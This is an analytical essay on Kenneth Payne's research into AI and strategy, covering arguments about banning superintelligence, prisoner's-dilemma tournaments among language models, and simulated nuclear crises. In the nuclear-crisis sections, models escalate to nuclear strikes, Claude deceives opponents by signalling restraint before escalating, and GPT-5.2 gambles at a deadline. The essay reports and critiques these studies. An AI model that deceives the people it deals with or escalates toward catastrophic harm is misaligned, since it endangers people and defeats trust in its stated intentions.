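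### The incentive to cheat

Payne called the security dilemma the "likely insurmountable" difficulty. In his view, nuclear arms control worked because the United States and a few others already had the bomb and "pulled up the drawbridge" behind them, through the IAEA and then the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He did not think anyone could do this with AI. Computing power is less scarce than uranium ore and harder to track. A state could wait for a competitor's breakthrough and copy it. A finished superintelligence would also be harder to detect than the Soviet missile sites in Cuba, which were visible from the air, because a spy could carry it on a hard drive.

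The ability to copy a model onto a hard drive is less of a problem than it looks, because the copy still needs chips to run on, and a state that wanted thousands of copies working at once would need a great many. The United States has been restricting exports of AI chips since 2022, a policy that thezvi, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, describes as ordinary and broadly popular. Easy copying is also hard to reconcile with Payne's fear in 2018 that a small lead in AI could be decisive. If rivals can steal the leader's model within weeks, the lead will not last, unless the leader can do something irreversible with it first.

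The diplomacy of November 2026 mostly supports Payne's view. The British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Nobody has signed the proposal so far.

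Presidents Trump and Xi also discussed AI that month. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said that AI should stay "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, found no such commitment in any written statement from the talks. These public statements neither limit what either country may build nor let anyone inspect it, but they show that the two main rivals are willing to say they want the same thing, which was far from obvious in 2023.

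### Browne's case for a ban

Three years after the exchange in the Lords, Browne made the opposing case in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026), published as he retired from the House. He also rejects the nuclear comparison, but because he thinks it understates the danger. A nuclear weapon cannot improve itself, copy itself or resist being switched off, and he expects a superintelligence to be able to do all three. Humanity has only narrowly avoided nuclear disaster with weapons under human command, so he would not count on the same luck with a weapon that acts on its own.

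Browne writes that the first atomic test went ahead only after scientists had calculated that it was extraordinarily unlikely to ignite the atmosphere, whereas leading AI scientists now say they see no technical means of controlling a system more intelligent than people. In 2025 he joined Hinton and more than 800 others in calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely and the public consents. He wants Britain to ban it at home first and then gather a coalition of states. He considers the country's AI Security Institute inadequate because it tests companies' models only with their permission.

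His best argument addresses the security dilemma. States cheat on arms control because the forbidden weapon would be useful to them. If nobody can control a superintelligence, a state that builds one loses along with everybody else, so it has nothing to gain by cheating. This argument can deter governments only if they believe it. A leader who sees a fair chance of keeping control, and suspects that a rival is about to build a superintelligence, may go ahead anyway, as Hendrycks and his co-authors feared. Progress in alignment could even make a ban harder to maintain, because cheating would look more worthwhile if control seemed more achievable.

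Payne's doubts about definition are also a bigger problem for a ban than for the European rules. Browne describes superintelligence as vastly more capable than humans in every domain and able to evade their control. A developer might learn that a system fits this description only after building it. A ban would therefore have to forbid some earlier step, such as training above a certain size, which brings back the thresholds. Browne does not say where he would draw the line or how inspectors would detect a secret project. Payne ended his article by calling for "fresh ideas" but offered none. In his 2025 briefing, he recommends that Britain build up its own AI capabilities while helping to establish international norms and safeguards. This is sensible enough but would not stop a state that wanted to cheat.

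### Machines that read minds

The arrival of language models changed Payne's mind about whether AI could understand other strategic actors. Payne (2021) had argued in *Minds Make Strategy* that AI "makes no attempt to understand the minds of other actors". It could find correlations in masses of data and make predictions in "toy universes" such as poker, but it could not gauge intentions in anything as open-ended as strategy.

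In April 2023 Payne told the Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that a year earlier he would have said machines calculate in a very different way from people, and would have pointed to AlphaGo. He had become less sure because of a Stanford paper that reported how GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, did on psychological tests designed for children. In the classic test, a girl leaves a marble in a basket and goes out, and somebody moves it to a box. The experimenter asks where she will look when she comes back. To answer "the basket", a child has to understand that the girl believes something false. Payne said that GPT-4 "sailed through" at about the level of a ten-year-old. He thought this mattered for deterrence and for deception, which exploits what an opponent wrongly believes.

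He developed the idea in Engelsberg Ideas' *Will machines make strategy?*, an essay that he probably wrote in the second half of 2023. It describes as recent the San Francisco protests of that July, in which people disabled driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. It cannot be later than 2 November 2024, when the magazine released an audio version, *Kenneth Payne asks: will machines make strategy?*

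Payne bases his essay's argument on the history of AI. Early researchers tried to imitate human thought with formal logic, and in the 1980s they wrote specialists' knowledge into programs by hand. These "expert systems" failed when they encountered anything new. Programming in the human mind's shortcuts, such as overconfidence or group loyalty, also looked hopeless because there are so many and they all work together. Payne suggests that language offers a way around this problem. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar thinks that humans developed language to gossip about one another. If so, the way people talk and write already contains much of human psychology. To predict how a sentence about a jealous colleague will end, a model has to learn something about how jealous people behave.

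Payne uses historical analogy as his example from strategy. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, Robert Kennedy argued that a surprise attack would be another Pearl Harbor, while Curtis LeMay said that anything less than an attack would be another Munich. Each man used a familiar story to understand the situation and the people in it. A model trained on human writing has absorbed many such stories.

In support, he cites a study in which emotionally anxious prompts made a model's later judgements more racist and ageist, and another in which language models did better than people at estimating how fictional characters would feel. He also cites Meta's program Cicero, which won at Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate in ordinary language and often lie. Its online opponents apparently did not realise that they were playing a machine. Cicero is weaker evidence, because it joined a language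 model to a planning engine like those used for chess, and Diplomacy, with its fixed rules, still belongs among the toy universes of 2021. The children's tests have been in psychology textbooks for decades, and a model may do well on them partly because it trained on the answers. The study of anxious prompts is stronger evidence, since nobody would have deliberately built that weakness into a machine.

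Payne also ran a test of his own, and found the experience eerie. He asked a language model whose training data ended in the summer of 2021 whether Russia would invade Ukraine, which it did the following February. He had the model use British intelligence analysts' probability scale. In nine runs out of ten it answered "likely", which Payne gives as 60 to 79 per cent. Its reasons included President Putin's defensiveness, secrecy and sensitivity to slights. This matched the portrait of him by Fiona Hill, a leading American expert on Russia, though the model also suggested that Hill might be oversimplifying him.

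Even so, this is weak evidence. Payne knew the outcome when he chose the question, and any hint in his wording could have influenced the answer. The ten runs all used one model, so they were not independent forecasts, and their agreement shows consistency rather than accuracy. By the summer of 2021 there was also a great deal of writing about Putin's character, Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 and the troops it had massed near Ukraine that spring. A model could have reached "likely" by summarising what worried analysts had already written. Information from after a model's stated cut-off date can also get in while a company continues to refine the model.

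The bigger problem is that there was only one case, and it ended in war. A common way of scoring forecasts squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 for an invasion and 0 for none, so a lower score is better. A forecast of 70 per cent scores 0.09 if the invasion comes and 0.49 if it does not. A model that gave 70 per cent for every crisis would have looked just as good as Payne's did on Ukraine. But over a set of crises of which half ended in invasion, it would average 0.29, which is worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50 per cent. Payne would also have needed crises that did not end in invasion to find out whether the model understood Putin. He later ran controlled experiments, but on a different question.

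Even so, the essay contradicts part of his earlier theory. In 2016 he argued that a machine without our evolutionary past would not think as we do. He now accepts that it can pick up some of our psychology second-hand, without a body or a childhood. That could help in the case of the automated fleet whose government suddenly cares about a captured patrol boat, since a model trained on millions of accounts of wounded pride might recognise the change. It would also help a machine manipulate people as HAL and Ava do, but it would not give the machine those characters' motives, since a model can describe a craving for status very well without having one.

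Payne is "sure" that the language models are not conscious, even though he thinks consciousness evolved to keep track of other minds, which he believes the models have begun to do. He does not call them general AI either, because there is more to intelligence than reading minds. He finds them inconsistent and lacking in imagination, and he hopes that nobody is seriously proposing to let them make geopolitical decisions. He expects them to advise the people who make those decisions, much as his model advised him about Putin.

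## 2025–2026: experiments with language models as strategists

In 2025 Payne began running experiments in which language models play repeatedly against opponents under rules he can vary. His earlier Ukraine test had asked one model a single question, and he already knew the answer. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), Payne and the Oxford researcher Baptiste Alloui-Cros used the prisoner's dilemma, a standard game for studying cooperation.

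Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. In a single round, a player scores more by defecting whatever the other player does, so two sensible players get 1 point each when they could have had 3.

Repetition changes this, because a player can punish a defection in a later round if the match continues. Suppose the match ends after each round with probability *p*, so that it lasts 1/*p* rounds on average, and that the opponent cooperates until you defect, then always defects. Cooperating throughout scores 3/*p* on average. Defecting throughout scores 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an average of 4 + 1/*p*. Cooperation is therefore better when *p* is below one half. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran tournaments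 with *p* at 10, 25 and 75 per cent, which include values on both sides of that threshold.

### Tournaments of the prisoner's dilemma

Six of the seven tournaments began with two copies each of twelve players. Ten were fixed strategies, such as Tit for Tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. The other two were language models, one from Google and one from OpenAI. In each of five phases, every player played every other player, and strategies that scored well got more copies in the next phase. Payne and Alloui-Cros multiplied each strategy's number of copies by the square of the ratio of its score to the average, so a strategy that scored 10 per cent above average grew by about 21 per cent before rounding.

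The tournaments used an older pair of models (GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash) and a newer one (GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash). The seventh tournament added Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. Most of these were their makers' small, cheap models, so the results provide little evidence about the best systems of 2025. Each prompt contained the rules, the value of *p* and the match so far, with instructions to maximise the total score and give a reason before the move. The models made 31,949 moves.

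The language models mostly did respectably. In the first six tournaments they ranked between fourth and ninth of twelve on points per move. With the newer models and *p* at 25 per cent, the population never changed. At 75 per cent, Gemini cooperated on only 2.2 per cent of its moves and grew from 2 copies to 16 out of 24, while GPT-4o mini cooperated on 95.7 per cent and was extinct by the third phase. The remaining 8 places went to a very simple rule, a version of Tit for Tat that opens by defecting.

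Payne and Alloui-Cros call the way a model tends to respond its "strategic fingerprint". In the seventh tournament, Claude cooperated 62.6 per cent of the time on the move after an opponent exploited it, compared with 47.3 per cent for OpenAI's model and 9.1 per cent for Gemini. Despite this forgiveness, Claude finished with 5 copies, compared with 6 for Gemini and 3 for OpenAI's model.

Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that the models were reasoning and not just repeating material about the game from their training data. Their most interesting evidence comes from a match with *p* at 75 per cent, in which Gemini miscalculated the game's average length as four rounds instead of one and a third. It then cooperated, which it almost never did in that tournament. The written reason does seem to have mattered, but a prior leaning towards cooperation could have produced both the bad arithmetic and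 the cooperative move. Ruling that out would require altering the written reason and seeing whether the move changed. The models' different styles of play are weaker evidence, since companies train their models differently even when they use the same texts. Payne and Alloui-Cros also ran each tournament only once.

They expected a betrayal to make a player think harder about the betrayer, as it would a person. Instead, Gemini discussed its opponent's likely strategy less often after the opponent defected (70.2 per cent of the sampled explanations) than after it cooperated (78.5 per cent).

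### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) gave three newer models a much richer game than the prisoner's dilemma, which has two moves and no talking. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One state had more warheads and the other had a bigger army. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total.

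On each turn, a model first assesses the crisis, its rival's honesty and its own ability to judge. It then forecasts the rival's next move and chooses a public signal and an action, which need not match. Both sides do this at the same time, so neither sees the other's signal until the following turn.

The models choose their actions from a ladder of 30 options adapted from the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn. Payne numbered the options from −95 (complete surrender) to 1,000 (a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres). 0 means returning all forces to where they started, 100 is all-out conventional war, 450 is a tactical nuclear strike on a military target and 850 is a threat to destroy cities. The models saw the descriptions without the numbers. The side that takes the more drastic action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of 5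 points wins. From 125 upwards, a move has a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident that pushes it up by one to three rungs. Only the side that had the accident learns that the escalation was accidental.

Nine games could run for up to 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and the side with more territory at the deadline won. The wins in the table exclude games that models played against themselves.

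| Model | Wins, no deadline | Wins, deadline | Games reaching 450 or more | Games reaching 850 or more | Games reaching 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 36% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 29% | 7% |

At low stakes, Claude's signals matched its actions 84 per cent of the time. In the middle of the ladder, 70 per cent of its actions went beyond what it had announced. Gemini's signals matched its actions only half the time, whatever the stakes.

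### What the 95 per cent means

The study's best-known figure, 95 per cent, has been used for two different results, both of which are in the paper. Both sides made nuclear signals in 95 per cent of games, and at least one side did in every game. Separately, 95 per cent of games reached the rung for tactical nuclear use or a higher one. The headline of King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), uses the figure for signalling, but Payne uses it in the same release for tactical nuclear use. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* gives the tactical result as 20 games out of 21. The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself, which ran for 40 turns without either side going beyond a statement that nuclear weapons were under consideration.

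The figure refers to nuclear use, but it probably overstates deliberate use a little. It includes every rung from 450 upwards, two of which are threats. Claude once chose 850 on the grounds that this stayed "below actual nuclear use". Payne also seems to count moves that reached a rung by accident, as he does at 1,000, where two of the three cases were accidents and Gemini's was deliberate.

Strategic nuclear threats, at 850 or more, occurred in 76 per cent of games. After 268 nuclear moves, including mere signals, the opponent de-escalated 25 per cent of the time. For moves at 450 or above, Payne gives 18 per cent in the main text and 14 per cent (4 cases out of 28) in an appendix. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), an article for King's, gives the 25 per cent figure for tactical use, where the paper has the lower figures. No model chose any of the eight options for giving ground, which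 ranged from a symbolic concession to surrender. The mildest action any model took was returning to the start line, chosen 45 times (6.9 per cent of choices).

### GPT-5.2 against a deadline

GPT-5.2 played one game against Gemini with a prompt stating that defeat would mean the end of its government and the imprisonment or execution of its leaders. The deadline was turn 20, and GPT-5.2 was behind. On turn 17 it announced that it would move tactical nuclear weapons forward (175), and did so. On turn 18 it signalled a nuclear threat (350) but launched only a conventional offensive (80). Gemini inferred that GPT-5.2's threats went further than its actions, and forecast all-out conventional war for turn 19.

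GPT-5.2 instead chose 725, a campaign of several tactical nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets". The accident rule then raised the move three rungs to 1,000, an attack on the enemy's capital and cities, which ended the game.

Payne writes that GPT-5.2 exploited its reputation for restraint, though he allows that the effect may not have been intentional. The turns themselves support a weaker claim. On turn 19 GPT-5.2 chose 725, as it had signalled, though Gemini could not see the signal in time. In the reasoning Payne quotes, GPT-5.2 wrote about being behind with almost no turns left and did not mention fooling Gemini. Claude provides a clearer case of deception. Before one sudden escalation, it wrote that its opponent probably expected restraint and that the move "exploits that miscalculation".

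The deadline effect looks real. GPT-5.2's average action rose from 78 on the ladder without a deadline to 200 with one. If deadlines made no difference to its chances of winning, there would be only about a 3% chance that all six of its wins would fall among the eight deadline games. But the scenarios also differed. The games without deadlines were about alliances and rising powers, while those with deadlines included a looming coup and an expected nuclear attack. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the scenarios. He mentions earlier rounds in which GPT-5.2 held back in the expected-attack scenario when nothing enforced the deadline. Those rounds offer a closer comparison, but he gives no figures for them.

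### Prompts and scoring

Judging by the prompts, the game's design encouraged much of the escalation. In the scenario where Gemini deliberately chose strategic nuclear war, its prompt included the claim that the side that strikes first will probably survive and the line "Success requires decisive nuclear action". Gemini struck on turn 4. Other prompts included warnings that backing down would make allies defect, or that there was no partial victory. Gemini's "madman" style was also partly assigned. It described itself as "intuitive with bravado", the exact words used in the briefing for the leader it was playing.

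Payne anticipated this objection in an appendix. He argues that some historical framing is useful because it lets models draw on what they know. Each model also kept its own style whichever leader it played, and different models responded very differently to the same prompts. When warned of an imminent attack, for instance, Claude pointed out significant gaps in the intelligence and opened by returning its forces to the start line. This is a good answer to the claim that the prompts dictated each model's style, but it doesn't explain the overall level of escalation, since every model received alarming prompts. Running the game with calmer prompts would help.

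I think the scoring is a bigger problem. Territory goes to whichever side acts more drastically, so a side that concedes almost always loses territory, and nothing in the scoring makes up for the loss. Armies wear down, but civilian deaths carry no penalty, and mutual destruction counts only if both sides choose 1,000 on the same turn. Threats against cities also gain less territory until one side has used a nuclear weapon, which makes using one more valuable. Payne finds the eight unused options puzzling and wonders whether training has made models unable to capitulate. A simpler explanation is that a player who wants to win has little reason to use those options.

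The same goes for gambling at the deadline. Suppose a model is certain to lose if it holds back, but has a 10 per cent chance of winning if it launches a nuclear strike. A real leader would weigh that chance against the survival of the country. In the game, a narrow defeat and annihilation both count as losses, so the strike is the correct move. In 2018 Payne expected machines to lack the human tendency to gamble when losing. GPT-5.2 did so, but a player coldly calculating the odds would have made the same move, so the game can't show whether the model has picked up the human tendency.

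### Machines and human players

Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment and Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, who both work on wargames, made the main published criticism. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), they consider treating games between language models as wargames a category error, because a wargame exists to study human judgement under pressure and a game without humans produces data about models. They find the escalation unsurprising. The published literature on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, and much less about how to back down or live with defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use their weapons. A model trained on this material would learn a distorted picture.

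Panda and Reddie credit Payne with more caution than the headlines, and he agrees that such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against human reasoning. But he also uses the results to challenge theories about states. GPT-5.2 lost games in which it had the stronger nuclear force, and Payne presents this as a problem for structural realism, which explains international politics mainly by the distribution of power. Panda and Reddie's criticism seems right here, because GPT-5.2 did not use its advantage and a government might have.

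Their explanation, based on the training texts, can't be complete, because three models presumably trained on much the same strategists' work behaved very differently. Payne guesses that a later stage of training, in which people rate a model's answers, left GPT-5.2 with a preference for restraint that a deadline could overcome. Panda and Reddie call this hypothesis reasonable but describe it as explaining why models escalate, which is nearly the reverse of what Payne proposed.

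The lack of human players also matters for Payne's claim about the nuclear taboo, the norm against using nuclear weapons that has held since 1945. He suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev, which recalls his early argument that machines lack the emotional basis of human strategy. But people given the same prompts and scoring might escalate too, as the answers to Slovic and Lin's survey suggest. Payne cites a 2024 experiment by Max Lamparth and colleagues that compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found the models more aggressive. That experiment used older models and a different game, so it doesn't provide a human figure to compare with Payne's 95 per cent.

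*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that Payne ran all his simulations in English, and asks whether the cultural associations of another language, such as Japanese, could strengthen a model's restraint. Payne has continued the project. Reletter's directory page for his newsletter, *Ken's Substack*, lists posts from about spring 2026 called "Project Jervis" and "Putin-bot enters the arena". The second introduces custom personas for his simulations. Running one model under several personas would be a good way to learn how much of its style comes from the role.

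### Skill and aims

Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that language models are a new form of strategic actor. Full strategic agency is the capacity to choose aims and to pursue them against other minds doing the same. The experiments are about pursuing aims, and they provide decent evidence of skill at it. In the nuclear games, Claude's forecasts came within 50 points of the opponent's actual move 66 per cent of the time, and Claude used its understanding of opponents to deceive them.

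People set the models' aims, prompting them to maximise their score in the tournaments and casting them as leaders with a country to defend in the crises. Payne calls the deception spontaneous, and nobody ordered the models to deceive, but the game's design comes close to inviting it because players choose a signal and an action separately and see their rival's past mismatches between the two. GPT-5.2 fought for its regime's survival as part of its role. The model's own continued operation was never at stake, so the games do not test Omohundro's argument that a capable agent will resist being switched off.

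GPT-5.2's restraint comes closest to an aim of the model's own. While losing games without a deadline, it kept listing the avoidance of nuclear war among its objectives, and Payne takes this as a sign that training had altered its ultimate goals. If he is right, the model still falls short of intrinsic motivation, because those goals came from people, though from OpenAI rather than whoever wrote the prompt. This is the principal–agent problem with two principals who want different things, and it could cause trouble for a user who assumed that the prompt was the model's only instruction. GPT-4o mini's refusal to defect in the earlier tournaments looks more like bad strategy than a rival aim, because it kept explaining that cooperation would earn more points.

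In the King's article of 17 February 2026, Payne wrote that nobody is giving ChatGPT the nuclear codes, but that deception, reputation management and context-dependent risk-taking matter for "any high-stakes AI deployment". He expects AI to take part soon in combat decisions lower on the escalation ladder. His comments in the 27 February press release are also about understanding how models reason. Neither piece discusses superintelligence or human extinction, which he had touched on in his 2025 RUSI briefing. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a separate RUSI commentary, takes a similar view of what simulations are for. It proposes using capable AI to explore how crises might unfold and leaving the decisions to people.

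Payne's most useful recommendation for AI safety is to test the same model under different time pressures. For example, a company that tests a negotiating agent only in unhurried talks will not know how it behaves in the last hour before a contract expires.
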